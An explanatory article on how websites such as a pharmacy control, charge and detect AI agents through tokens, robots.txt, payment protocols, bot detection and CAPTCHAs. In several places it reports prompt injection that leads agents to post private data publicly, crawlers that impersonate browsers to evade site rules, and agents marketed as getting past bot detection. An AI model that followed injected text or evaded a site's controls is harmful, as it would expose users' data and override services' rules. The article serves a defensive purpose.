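# How online services can enforce access, consent and licensing rules on AI agents

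## Why rules need to be enforced by the service

An AI agent is software that uses online services to carry out a task for a user, who may be a person or an organisation. Agents already compare prices, book hotels, fill in forms and collect invoices from suppliers' portals. The operator is the company or person that runs the agent. The service is the website or institution that receives the agent's requests and decides whether to carry them out. The service often has no contract with the operator and cannot inspect the agent's code, so its rules on access, consent and licensing have to work on software that someone else wrote.

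An online pharmacy might receive four kinds of request from agents. One agent reads a product page. Another, acting for a patient, opens the patient's order history. A third, acting for the same patient, buys $40 of vitamins. A fourth, acting for a doctor, delivers a prescription for a controlled drug, a medicine whose supply the law restricts because people can misuse it. A wrong decision about the product page would do the pharmacy very little harm, but a wrong decision about the drug could injure someone.

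### From instruction to response

Suppose the patient tells an agent to reorder last month's vitamins and spend no more than $40. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) explains how an agent's language model works through such a task in a loop. The model observes the page's current state, reasons about the next step, selects an action, carries it out through a tool such as a browser, and feeds the result into the next round. Some agents read the page from screenshots, others from its underlying code.

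When the model chooses to press "Place order", the browser sends the pharmacy a request. *HTTP Semantics*, the basic web standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines the format. Each request specifies a method (GET, for example, retrieves a page) and a target. It may also include content, such as a completed form, and header fields that describe the client, which is the software that sent the request. The service returns a response with a status code, such as 200 for success, 401 if the request lacks valid credentials, or 403 if the credentials are valid but insufficient. The pharmacy can decide on each request separately, so it can show an agent the product page and then refuse the same agent's order.

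The pharmacy receives the agent's order but never sees the patient's own words, so an order for two bottles looks the same whether the patient asked for two or the model misread the request. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, contrasts the click of a button, which gives a clear and auditable sign of what the user wants, with the unstructured text, images and recordings that an agent has to interpret.

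Security engineers divide the pharmacy's decision into authentication, which is checking who is making a request, and authorization, which is deciding what that party may do. Digital signatures and access tokens help with both. A digital signature is a value that the sender computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. An access token is a short-lived credential that saves the user from sharing a password. IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021) describes it as representing a particular scope and lifetime of access. An authorization server issues the token with the account owner's approval.

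### What the service sees

A web server can record a request's source address, time, header fields and encrypted connection settings. Kang and colleagues logged all of these on a test site and used a script in the page to record clicks, scrolling and mouse movements. How clearly these records identify an agent depends a good deal on where the agent runs.

A hosted agent runs on its operator's computers, so the pharmacy sees those computers and not the patient's. In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison sent ChatGPT agent, a hosted agent from OpenAI, to a page that logged its headers (Willison, 2025, *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*). One header described the browser as Chrome on a Mac, while another gave the platform as Linux. A third named chatgpt.com, and the request carried a signature that any site could check against a key OpenAI publishes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*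 describes the same arrangement for a newer hosted browser. Google's hosted agents include the name Google-Agent in their headers, and Google publishes the address ranges they use. Google's *Changelog* dates the Google-Agent label to March 20, 2026.

A local agent runs on the user's own device, often inside the browser the user already has open. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes a browser extension that clicks links and fills in forms "using your existing logins". When a patient uses such an agent on a pharmacy's website, the requests come from the patient's home connection and browser, inside the patient's logged-in session. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, studied seven browsing agents, five of them local, and explain that a site cannot tell local agents from people by IP address and browser name alone. On the team's MacBook, three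 agents from different makers gave the test site an identical set of browser characteristics, because the site was mostly measuring the laptop.

One product can use both routes. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the Gemini Spark agent can work through the user's local browser, where it can reach every site the user is signed into. It can also work through a remote browser, where the task stops at a sign-in page until the user takes over. If the user closes the laptop partway through a task, Spark may move the task to the remote browser. The pharmacy could then receive requests for the same task first from the user's home IP address and later from an unfamiliar machine.

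An agent can also skip the page and call a programming interface, which lets software request data or actions in a fixed format. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, treats the agent's software as a client that uses access tokens to make requests on the data owner's behalf. The pharmacy can check what a token covers and refuse any other request. The protocol also requires servers to accept only tokens meant for them, so a token for the patient's calendar does not give access to the pharmacy's service.

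A service can see an agent's authority most clearly through a programming interface, but only if the agent uses it. South warns that agents operating a visual interface bypass the authorization controls on programming interfaces. If the patient's token covers only product searches, the same agent could still open the website in the patient's browser and reach the order history there. The pharmacy therefore needs equivalent checks on its website and its programming interface. A newer technique called WebMCP lets a web page offer named functions to an agent in the browser. Galilee, Papper and Galloni explain in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that these functions reuse the user's existing session. Calling one is tidier than simulating a click, but it still relies on the patient's login rather than a narrower token.

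Services can recognise only some agents from what they disclose. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Seven published stable browser identifiers and address ranges, while six used Chrome-like identifiers with residential or local addresses. For 21, the index found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. These counts come from public documentation rather than tests, and the field has changed since. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer concludes that site operators can no longer tell whether a visitor is a human, a legitimate agent or a scraper. His conclusion is too strong for hosted agents that sign their requests, but it fits a local agent whose operator discloses nothing.

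### Checks in the agent and checks at the service

Operators build restraints into their agents. A model may refuse a harmful task, and the surrounding software may ask the user before making a purchase. Google says it aims to have Gemini in Chrome ask for confirmation before submitting a web form or opening a site with highly sensitive health data, and that Gemini may leave the final payment step to the user. Google also says these safeguards do not guarantee protection against all risks. Anthropic says its own checks reduce the risk but "cannot eliminate it". Both companies warn in particular about prompt injection, in which someone hides text in a web page or email and the model treats it as an instruction.

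Even if all these restraints worked perfectly, the pharmacy would not know which ones a given agent had. Staufer and colleagues report that ChatGPT Agent required the user's approval at checkout, while Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, carried on by itself once the user had started a task. Seven of the 30 agents had open-source frameworks, and anyone who can edit code can remove a confirmation step from one. The IETF's web standard also allows software to meet a requirement for user confirmation through a setting that the user chose in advance.

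Relying on the client in this way is an old mistake, which MITRE's public list of software weaknesses calls client-side enforcement of server-side security (*CWE-602*). In MITRE's example, a server accepts two commands, one to log a user in and one to change that user's address. The client program sends the second command only if the first succeeds, but the server doesn't check that the user has logged in. An attacker can therefore remove the login step from the client and change the address for any username. A pharmacy that ships vitamins on the assumption that agents always ask the patient first has made the same design error.

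The remedy is to repeat every client-side security check on the server. Client-side checks are still useful because they catch honest mistakes early. MITRE also points out that if the server receives input the client should have blocked, that input may be evidence of an attack.

Even a check that runs on the service's own server can fail if it relies on what an agent reports about itself. One example is a check of the user-agent string, a header field in which client software describes itself, usually for compatibility and statistics. The IETF discourages software from using another program's name, but the protocol doesn't prevent it. If software does so anyway, under the standard, recipients should assume that the user wants pages tailored to that name. The pharmacy can filter out every request labelled Google-Agent, but the filter works only while agents use that label. Kang and colleagues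 cite an observation by the network company Cloudflare that Perplexity got around sites' crawling rules by imitating an ordinary user's browser, and Amazon has taken Perplexity to court after complaining that Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Robots.txt, the file in which a site posts its crawling rules, also depends on voluntary compliance, and Google says that fetchers acting on a user's request generally ignore it.

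Server-side enforcement therefore needs evidence that the client cannot make up, such as the pharmacy's own records, a signature from a key the impostor does not hold, or a token that the pharmacy's authorization server issued. In the usual layout, which South describes, an enforcement point, such as a gateway in front of the website, intercepts each request. A separate decision point checks the request against the service's policy and returns "permit" or "deny". The server then will not release the controlled drug without a valid prescription on file, even if a hijacked agent requests it repeatedly.

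A genuine login identifies the patient but doesn't show what an agent is allowed to do. If a pharmacy checks only the login, a local agent in the patient's browser can do everything the patient can. South observes that services often log an agent's actions in the same way as the user's own, so nobody can tell afterwards who did what.

### Four separate questions

A login shows, at most, whose account a request concerns. The pharmacy must also determine whether automated software may enter at all, who operates it, what the user permitted, and whether the person or company behind the request holds a licence for the act. *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) lists similar questions for agents in general: which agent is acting, on whose behalf, who authorized it, for what and for how long. It omits licences, which matter as soon as an agent deals with a regulated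 trade.

People confuse these questions because one piece of evidence often seems to answer several of them. A valid signature from ChatGPT agent, for example, gives the site a web address and a key, as IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026) explains, but the site must still choose whether to log, slow down, allow or block that address. The signature also doesn't identify the patient. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* classes the agent's access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control it, so the same operator's signature may accompany requests from a careful customer or from a thief with a stolen password. A patient's consent can let an agent see everything in the patient's account, but it cannot give the agent the power to prescribe.

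| Act at the pharmacy | May software enter? | Who operates it? | What did the user permit? | Does the act require a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a product page | The pharmacy's choice | Relevant if the pharmacy favours or bars some operators | Little to settle, since the page is public | No |
| Viewing a patient's order history | The pharmacy's choice | Helps the pharmacy trace and block abuse | The patient must have granted access to this record | Not for a patient viewing their own record |
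| Buying $40 of vitamins | The pharmacy's choice | Helps with fraud and disputes | The patient must have agreed to this purchase | Not for the buyer |
| Receiving a prescription for a controlled drug | The pharmacy's choice | The pharmacy needs to know whose software sent it | The doctor must have authorised this prescription | Yes, the doctor's |

A pharmacy could avoid most of this work by refusing all automated traffic, but it would lose sales. Galilee and colleagues write, "Block it and you block your customer". Their employer, Cloudflare, sells tools for handling agents and so has a stake in the argument. The description is still fair for the vitamin order, where the agent acts for a paying patient, but it applies much less to an agent that copies every product page and buys nothing.

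### What the service cannot control

A service controls only what passes through it. Suppose the patient has properly authorised an agent to read the order history, and the pharmacy makes every check it should before sending the page. A copy then exists on the patient's device or the operator's computers, and the pharmacy can't control how that copy is used by refusing requests. The web has always worked this way. The IETF notes that client software may run in the background and save its results for later inspection, with no person present when the request goes out.

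The danger is greater when the client follows instructions it finds in what it reads. One of Google's examples of prompt injection is an instruction to take private information from a user's emails or documents and post it on a public website. If an agent did this with the order history, the pharmacy would log one authorised request for the right patient's record, and the agent would post the data to another company's server. The pharmacy cannot retrieve data it has already sent, but it can decide beforehand how much to send, perhaps the last three orders instead of ten years of them, and it can refuse the agent's next request.

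## Setting the terms of access and charging for it

For each of the four requests, the pharmacy first has to decide whether to admit the agent, admit it on a condition, charge it, send it to a separate interface or refuse it. Here is one workable set of choices.

| Act at the pharmacy | Rule | What the pharmacy's server does |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a product page | Admit, then charge | Gives each visitor 100 pages a day free, then requires one cent a page |
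| Viewing a patient's order history | Admit on a condition | Checks for a token that covers order history, then sends the last three orders |
| Buying $40 of vitamins | Admit on a condition | Holds the order until the patient approves it |
| Delivering a prescription for a controlled drug | Send to a separate interface | Refuses prescriptions on the public website and accepts them only where it can check the doctor's licence |

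The table leaves out many acts, such as changing a delivery address, and an agent will eventually try one of them. The server should refuse any act that has no rule.

The one-cent charge targets companies that copy the whole catalogue. A pharmacy earns its money when a patient buys something, so it has little reason to charge a shopper's agent for looking. A news publisher is in a different position because reading is all a visitor comes to do. Reuters and Time now block AI bots by default and admit only those they have approved, according to Southern (2026), in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*. Since September, Cloudflare has blocked agents by default on pages that carry ads, while still letting search crawlers in, according to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* (2026). An agent doesn't click on ads, as Galilee and colleagues point out, so the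 publisher pays to serve the visit and earns nothing from it.

### How a service publishes its terms

Robots.txt is a plain text file at the root of a website, and sites have used it since 1994. The IETF made the convention a formal standard, RFC 9309, in 2022. The file groups its rules under the names of crawlers, which are programs that fetch pages automatically. The pharmacy might write this:

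```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /account/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Allow: /products/
```

The asterisk group keeps crawlers in general out of patients' accounts, and the GPTBot group keeps OpenAI's training crawler out of the whole site. The pharmacy added the last group so that ChatGPT-User, which fetches a page when someone asks ChatGPT to read it, could see the products. Under RFC 9309, however, a crawler that finds a group with its own name ignores the asterisk group and may fetch any path that no rule in its own group mentions. The pharmacy has therefore accidentally opened /account/ to ChatGPT-User and needs to repeat the Disallow line in the ChatGPT-User group.

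A firewall can also cancel the rules in a site's robots.txt file without anyone noticing. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a crawler gets a 403 response when it requests the file, the standard treats the site as unrestricted, whereas a server error in the 500 range counts as a complete ban.

Even a correct robots.txt file only records what the site's owner wants. Mehri and colleagues quote the standard's warning that its rules "are not a form of access authorization". The pharmacy's login page protects the order history, while the Disallow line only keeps compliant crawlers from requesting pages they couldn't read anyway.

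Robots.txt was designed to specify which parts of a site crawlers may visit, but many site owners now care more about how a page is used after it is fetched. AI companies have partly addressed this concern by crawling under different names for different purposes. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) distinguishes crawlers that gather training data from those that fetch pages for an assistant and those that supply an AI search engine. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a name for all three purposes, so a site can allow search and refuse training. Google offers a similar choice through a label called Google-Extended. A site that disallows it limits some uses of its content in Google's generative models without changing what Google's search crawler collects.

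This approach requires a site to keep up with every company's list of names. Cloudflare's Content Signals Policy instead lets the owner add a single line to robots.txt that says yes or no to search, AI input (use in an AI system's answers) and AI training. The IETF set up a working group on AI preferences in early 2025 to agree on a common vocabulary. One of its drafts defines the categories of use, and another describes how to attach a preference to content through robots.txt or a Content-Usage header. A newspaper could refuse training, for example, by sending "train-ai=n" with an article. Both were still drafts at the end of 2025.

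TechRadar's *‘We believe this is a practical step toward an open web’* reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are backing a new way for websites to opt out of AI training. Their support could matter a good deal if they honour the opt-out, since they run some of the biggest crawlers. But the opt-out would not bind companies that had never signed up to it.

Really Simple Licensing, or RSL, goes further by letting a site state a price. A group of publishers and web companies launched it in September 2025 and released version 1.0 that December. A line in robots.txt points to a separate licence file, which sets out the permitted uses and the terms for them. The owner can offer content for free, require only attribution, or charge by subscription, for each crawl, or each time a model uses the content in an answer. A crawler can ignore the licence file as easily as robots.txt, but a site can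 enforce its terms with RSL's licence tokens, which a server can check before it releases any content.

### Whether crawlers follow the rules

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest controlled test, run at Duke University. The researchers collected about 3.9 million requests to 36 of the university's websites in February and March 2025. On one busy site, they posted three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. On the other sites, they left the files unchanged and tracked how often bots read them. They analyzed 130 bots that identified themselves.

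Bots complied less as the rules became stricter, so they were most likely to break the rules that matter most to site owners. Crawlers that gather data for search-engine optimisation complied the most, and search engengines' crawlers were among the least compliant. AI assistants and AI data scrapers fell in between, and AI search crawlers rarely checked robots.txt.

An earlier and much smaller test had a more reassuring result. According to Kim and colleagues, *Somesite I Used To Crawl* recorded visits from seven AI crawlers. Six had operators that promised to respect robots.txt, and all six did. The seventh was Bytespider, which ignored the file, but its operator, ByteDance, had made no such promise. The two results are compatible, because most of the crawlers in the smaller test had operators that had promised to comply, and such crawlers tend to do so. The Duke team also found that some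 apparent violations by otherwise compliant bots may have come from impostors using their names.

Neither test provides much evidence about agents that act for a particular person. ChatGPT-User made 3,029 of the roughly 762,000 visits in the Duke data, or 0.4%. Bots with recognisable names accounted for about 42% of all visits, and the rest came from people and software that the researchers could not easily tell apart.

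Many sites have not posted any rules for AI crawlers. Mehri and colleagues drew a random sample of 600 websites of young business-software and finance companies and read their robots.txt files on October 7, 2026. Of the 569 sites that gave a usable answer, 467 named no AI crawler. Eighteen blocked at least one training crawler, five blocked a crawler that fetches pages at a user's request, and three blocked an AI search crawler. Twenty-six carried a Content-Signal line. Mehri and colleagues run a company that measures visibility in AI search, but they set their main counting rules before collecting the data, and the result is plausible for firms that want attention. Blocking is more common among reputable news sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found that 60.0% of them disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The reputable sites barred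 15.5 AI crawlers on average.

Robots.txt also has no effect on software that doesn't use a listed name, and most agents in the *2025 AI Agent Index* were not documented as disclosing by default that they were AI. A local agent that identifies itself as Chrome matches none of the named groups in the pharmacy's file, and its maker may not consider it a crawler.

### Withholding the page until someone pays

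A service can enforce a price by withholding content until its server receives proof of payment. The web has had a status code for this, 402 "Payment Required", since the 1990s. The IETF's standard still reserves the code for future use and doesn't specify how to pay, so companies have had to work out the payment process themselves.

Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl, which opened for private testing in July 2025, lets a site owner set a price per request and choose whether to allow, charge or block each crawler. When a crawler on the "charge" list requests a page, Cloudflare returns a 402 response with the price in a header. The crawler can then repeat the request with a header that accepts the price, or it can avoid the extra round trip by stating the most it will pay in its first request. Cloudflare then delivers the page, adds the charge to the crawler operator's account and later passes the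 money to the site. Crawlers have to sign their requests so that an impostor can't charge pages to another operator's account.

This arrangement suits a company that crawls millions of pages and can open an account in advance. It suits an agent less well if the agent needs one page from a site it has never visited. x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase released in 2025, puts the payment into the web exchange itself. Suppose a price-comparison agent has used up its 100 free pages at the pharmacy and wants the page for vitamin D, which now costs one cent:

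1. The agent sends an ordinary GET request for the page.
2. The pharmacy's server returns status 402 and withholds the page. The response gives the price, the currency, the payment network, the pharmacy's payment address and a time limit. If the currency is USDC, a digital token worth one dollar, the price appears as 10,000, because each token divides into a million units.
3. The agent's wallet software compares the price with its budget. If the price fits, the software signs an authorisation that covers the amount, the recipient, an expiry time and a number that works only once.
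4. The agent repeats the GET request and puts the signed authorisation in a header.
5. The pharmacy checks the signature and the amount. It can leave this work to a facilitator, a payment company that verifies the authorisation and submits it to the blockchain, the shared ledger on which the token moves.
6. Once the payment has settled, the server returns status 200, the page and a receipt.

The pharmacy doesn't need to trust the agent in this exchange. If the agent skips the payment, it gets no page. If it changes the amount after signing, the signature fails, and if it sends an old authorisation again, the repeated single-use number reveals the reuse. However, a server that sends the page as soon as the signature looks valid may find that the wallet was empty. The pharmacy might accept that risk for one cent to save time, but it should wait for settlement before releasing an expensive report.

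In the user's wallet that Galilee and colleagues describe, a person sets a budget once and the agent spends within it, leaving a receipt for each payment. The publisher can then prove which agent fetched which page, and the agent's side can prove that it paid. Galilee and colleagues suggest that a recipe site could support itself by charging a fraction of a cent per fetch, and that a local newspaper could license an article at the moment of reading, with no login or prior deal. They offer no figures on how many agents would pay. Cloudflare announced its wallets on August 4, 2026. Manic (2026) writes in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* that the wallets extend paid access from crawlers to any caller and any resource, and that identity is optional.

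Optional identity is convenient for a page about vitamin D, but the pharmacy learns very little about the payer from a payment, since a thief's agent can spend a cent as easily as a customer's. The pharmacy should therefore never treat payment for access as permission to open an order history. The x402 protocol also does not settle how an agent should pay for the vitamins themselves with a patient's card, which raises separate questions about approval.

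Licence tokens work better when a company wants many pages on agreed terms. Under RSL, a price-comparison company could accept the pharmacy's terms at a licence server, receive a token and send it with every request for the catalogue. The pharmacy would refuse requests without a valid token and could stop renewing the company's token if the company broke the terms. The token only controls access, so the pharmacy could not tell whether the company was breaking the licence by training a model on the pages. A site that charges a fee for each use in an AI answer also cannot check how often its pages are used, so it has to rely on the AI company's count.

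Visitors can also avoid any of these charges when the service cannot recognise whom to charge. If the pharmacy charges only declared agents, a scraper can avoid the fee by posing as a shopper. The rule in the table therefore applies to every visitor. Few patients will read more than 100 product pages in a day, so the pharmacy does not need to decide who is human. A determined scraper can still spread its requests over many internet addresses and use each one to take 100 free pages.

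### The refusals of autumn 2026

In October 2026, several large services chose to refuse agents or admit them only on their own terms, according to a report by The Verge excerpted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme. Delta Air Lines prevents agents from booking tickets for users, and JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab have confirmed that they block agents from customers' accounts. Users also reported new obstacles at Cars.com and Amtrak, though some such blocks may be accidental, because security systems can mistake agents for scrapers. In November, United Airlines also banned AI bots from booking flights, according to Delaware Public Media's *United Airlines bans AI bots from booking flights* (2026).

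Yelp's reason is the simplest, since reviews are what it has to sell. *亞馬遜、Yelp聯手金融航空業 築牆封殺AI購物助手*, a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026), puts the expected income from Yelp's licensing deals with OpenAI, Perplexity and others at tens of millions of dollars a year. Yelp's robots.txt also bars crawlers by default.

The banks cite security. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said that the company stops dozens of attempts each week by AI assistants to move customers' money, and JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon said he did not want thousands of "rogue agents" acting as they pleased. Wurster's figure doesn't separate thefts from transfers that customers had requested. Still, a bank that can't tell the two apart has a good reason to stop both, because a transfer can be very hard to reverse.

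The banks have also left some access open. Customers can still let an assistant see balances and other read-only data through intermediaries such as Plaid, which connects bank accounts to other software. Schwab is building its own Model Context Protocol server and meanwhile steers customers towards its in-house assistant, Charley. This resembles the pharmacy's rule for prescriptions, in that the bank closes its ordinary website to agents and prepares a separate interface that it controls.

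Travel companies give more varied reasons. United was concerned that bots could expose sensitive personal information or make unintended purchases. Delta said it had not authorised any partner to let outside assistants book for customers, but was evaluating the technology. Booking Holdings, the online travel group, declined to work with agents because it could not guarantee hotel rooms, verify travellers' identities or handle complicated cancellations across several orders. Expedia faces much the same difficulties but has chosen to cooperate, according to 虎嗅网's *银行封杀AI Agent，不是怕被盗，是怕1.6万亿存款被AI搬家* (2026), a Chinese commentary. Its choice suggests that these problems, though real, don't force a company to refuse.

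The same commentary argues that services keep agents out more for money than for security. Citing the Financial Times, it notes that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. If agents began moving that cash to better accounts and the banks had to pay 1.5% on all of it to compete, it would cost them $24 billion a year. Airlines could likewise lose the chance to sell seat upgrades during booking. The $24 billion is an upper limit at that interest rate, because customers keep much of this money for bills and would not move it for a small return. The security risk is also real, even if the motive is commercial. A service that cares only about security should be willing to admit agents once it can verify them and limit what they do, so the next year or two may show which motive was stronger.

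Operators reply, as Cloudflare does, that a service that blocks an agent blocks its own customer. Meta made this argument when services blocked its personal agent, Muse (Neely, 2026, *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*). EFF, an American digital-rights group, makes a broader case for automated access, listing comparison shopping, journalism, research and the preservation of old websites among its benefits.

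The argument is weaker for a bank than for a pharmacy selling vitamins, because a bank's customers can log in themselves and are unlikely to change banks over one refused transfer. Morgan Stanley forecasts that agents could account for 20% of American online commerce, or $385 billion, by 2030. If that is roughly right, refusing agents will become expensive for shops. Some retailers have already decided to let them in. After Amazon blocked Muse, Meta agreed with Walmart, Gap, Sephora, Best Buy and others that Muse could shop on their sites, and Shopify opened its network of shops to agents.

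### A shared standard for agents and businesses

Separate agreements between every agent and every shop would take a lot of work. On October 6, 2026, Meta and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents for businesses, announced a common standard called the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) lists Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart as the other companies developing it.

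Personal Agent Protocol's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent* starts from the complaint that a company today either blocks an agent or lets it do everything the user can, and sets out the steps in between. In its hotel example, any agent may search for rooms, see reservations after the user signs in, and book a room with the user's approval. The pharmacy could use almost the same sequence for its product pages, order history and vitamin sales.

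A company publishes its terms in a file called poppy.json at a fixed address on its website. The file lists where an agent should sign the user in, which programming interfaces it can use and what permissions it can request. *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (PyTorchKR, 2026), an account from a Korean developer forum, gives an example with separate permissions for seeing and changing orders. The example marks changes to orders as irreversible and both permissions as involving personal data, so the agent's software has some warning before it requests either.

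Unlike robots.txt, the file leads to checks that run on the company's own systems. The user normally signs in on the company's page and chooses whether the agent may view the account, make changes or both. The company then gives the agent an access token limited to those permissions. Turkish Airlines lets agents look up fares and flight status but requires a member's approval before payment for an upgrade. Mercury, a financial technology company, is more permissive than Schwab or JPMorgan because it accepts requests to send money, though it says it acts on them only after they pass the account's approval policy.

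Reported adoption has been quick. Sierra released version 1.0 on November 13, five weeks after the first draft, and announced that it was enabled for all Muse users and all Shopify merchants. PyTorchKR counts more than 100 design partners. But when PyTorchKR checked the files of Mercury and three Shopify shops on November 17, all four still used version 0.4, which is incompatible with 1.0, so an agent built only for 1.0 could not have used any of them. Signed approvals, and payments tied to them, were still listed as future work.

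*Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026) notes that Stripe and Shopify already take part in a rival scheme run by Visa. A shop may therefore have to support both the protocol and Visa's scheme for a while, and agents don't have to use either. If a patient's agent ignores poppy.json and opens the pharmacy's website in the patient's own browser, the pharmacy can apply its rules for agents only if it detects that software is doing the clicking.

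## Telling agents from people

When an agent does not identify itself, the service has to rely on indirect evidence. The pharmacy can look at where a connection comes from, what software opened it and how the visitor behaves on the page, or it can give the visitor a test. Engineers developed most of these methods to catch simple bots that send spam or try thousands of stolen passwords, which have little in common with an agent working in a patient's own browser.

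### What the signals measure

A network address shows whose network a connection comes from and roughly where. Heavy traffic from a rented server in a data centre is probably automated, since people rarely browse from one. But many people can share an address. A virtual private network (VPN) sends its customers' traffic through shared machines, and Mozilla (2026) reports that sites routinely block VPN users indiscriminately. Google's *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025) describes a similar problem with hosted agents, whose operators mix the traffic of many users, so a site that reacts to a few abusive ones may penalise them all.

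The connection provides a second clue. A browser opens an encrypted connection by listing the encryption methods it supports, and different programs send different lists. The pharmacy can therefore notice when a visitor that claims to be Chrome connects like a simple download script. Code in the page can then collect the browser version, operating system, screen resolution and installed fonts, which Kang and colleagues describe as the usual components of a browser fingerprint. These details expose a crude script but do little to identify an agent that drives a genuine copy of Chrome.

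Behavioural signals include typing rhythm, mouse paths and scrolling patterns. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) explains that mouse movements and timing carry traces of human nerves and muscles that software does not naturally produce. Wang and colleagues asked people and seven agents to book a flight, shop and use a forum. Typing, scrolling and mouse movement distinguished the agents from the people and from one another. The team's detector recognised all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection recognised one.

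Local agents are the hardest to tell from people because they share the patient's connection and browser, so the first two kinds of evidence point to the patient. The pharmacy may also see a single session that is partly human and partly automated, for example when the patient signs in by hand, lets the agent fill the basket and then checks the total.

Many detectors have no category for AI agents. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested three behavioural detectors that had to label every visitor either human or bot. They labelled 30.0%, 34.5% and 39.1% of AI agents as human. Adding "AI agent" as a third label eliminated these errors. The distinguishing signals came from how automation software generates clicks and keystrokes, not from pauses while the language model was processing.

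That encouraging result may not last. If the signal comes from the automation software, an ordinary update to that software could change it. Some agent makers also don't want their agents to be detected. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) studied six popular web agents and notes that two advertise in their documentation that they can get past bot detection.

### How agents do on human tests

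A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as picking out the traffic lights in a grid of photographs. *COGNITION* (2025) tested image-reading language models on a range of these puzzles. On average, the models solved 42.3% at the first attempt. They often scored above 80% on recognising objects, but stayed below 20% on six types of puzzle, including clicking items in the right order and counting dice.

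A 20% success rate protects a site less than it seems to, because most sites let visitors retry. If each attempt is independent, a model with three attempts passes 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). The pharmacy could allow only one attempt, but more patients would then fail too. The tested models are also a year old, and the six hard puzzle types may no longer be hard. Mozilla wrote in June 2026 that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people. The *COGNITION* results don't support that for every type of puzzle, but it is the safer assumption for a site choosing its defences.

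Some newer tests examine how a visitor reaches the answer. *HLL* (2026), a benchmark for agents such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, includes a version in which both the visitor's actions and the final answer must pass. Such tests use behavioural detection, so they share its errors. No puzzle can rule out an agent running on the user's own computer, because the user may be at the screen and can solve the puzzle when the agent stops to ask. A correct answer then shows that a person was present for a few seconds, but not whether the person or the agent is in control afterwards.

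### What a detector's mistakes cost

Suppose the pharmacy has 100,000 sessions in a week and 1% of them come from agents. Its detector catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people. Because there are 99 times as many people as agents, even that small error rate produces 990 false alarms, more than the 900 agents it catches.

| Out of 100,000 sessions | If 1% are agents | If 10% are agents |
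|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Agents flagged | 900 | 9,000 |
| Agents missed | 100 | 1,000 |
| People wrongly flagged | 990 | 900 |
| People as a share of all those flagged | 52% | 9% |

Most of the visitors the same detector flags are people in the first case, compared with about one in eleven in the second. A detector that missed 39.1% of agents, like the worst of the three human-or-bot detectors, and still flagged 1% of people would do worse. Among 100,000 visitors, 1% of them agents, it would flag 609 agents and 990 people, so 62% of those flagged would be people.

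The pharmacy therefore needs to measure what share of its own sessions come from agents, because published figures are a poor guide. The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* reports that automated systems make about 58% of requests for web content. But that figure counts requests rather than sessions, and a single crawler can make thousands of requests. It also covers every kind of automation, most of which never reaches a checkout. Agents may well account for 10% of sessions on the pharmacy's product pages and under 1% on its payment page.

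When agents make up 1% of sessions, refusing everyone the pharmacy flags turns away 11 people for every 10 agents. Refusal then makes sense only if one unwanted agent does more harm than losing 1.1 patients. When agents make up 10% of sessions, the pharmacy turns away one person for every 10 agents, and refusal is much easier to justify. Even then, some of the agents it turns away were shopping for paying patients.

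Asking flagged visitors for more proof reduces the number of people wrongly turned away. If 95% of the wrongly flagged people pass a second check, the pharmacy loses about 50 of them instead of 990. The second check should depend on what the visitor is doing. The pharmacy can slow down a visitor who seems to be copying the catalogue, and it can ask a suspicious session for a fresh login code before showing an order history. It already holds every vitamin order until the patient approves it, so an undetected agent gains very little at that point. Cloudflare has begun to describe its own approach in these terms. In *Everything we launched during Agents Week*, Jones, Samborski and Liao summarise it as continuous trust in place of a one-time judgement of risk.

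### Agents and people blocked by mistake

A detector can work as designed and still stop a visitor the service wants. Despite Meta's agreement with Walmart, Muse ran into checks on Walmart's site that ask visitors to confirm they are human. The checks were not built to stop Muse, according to InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026).

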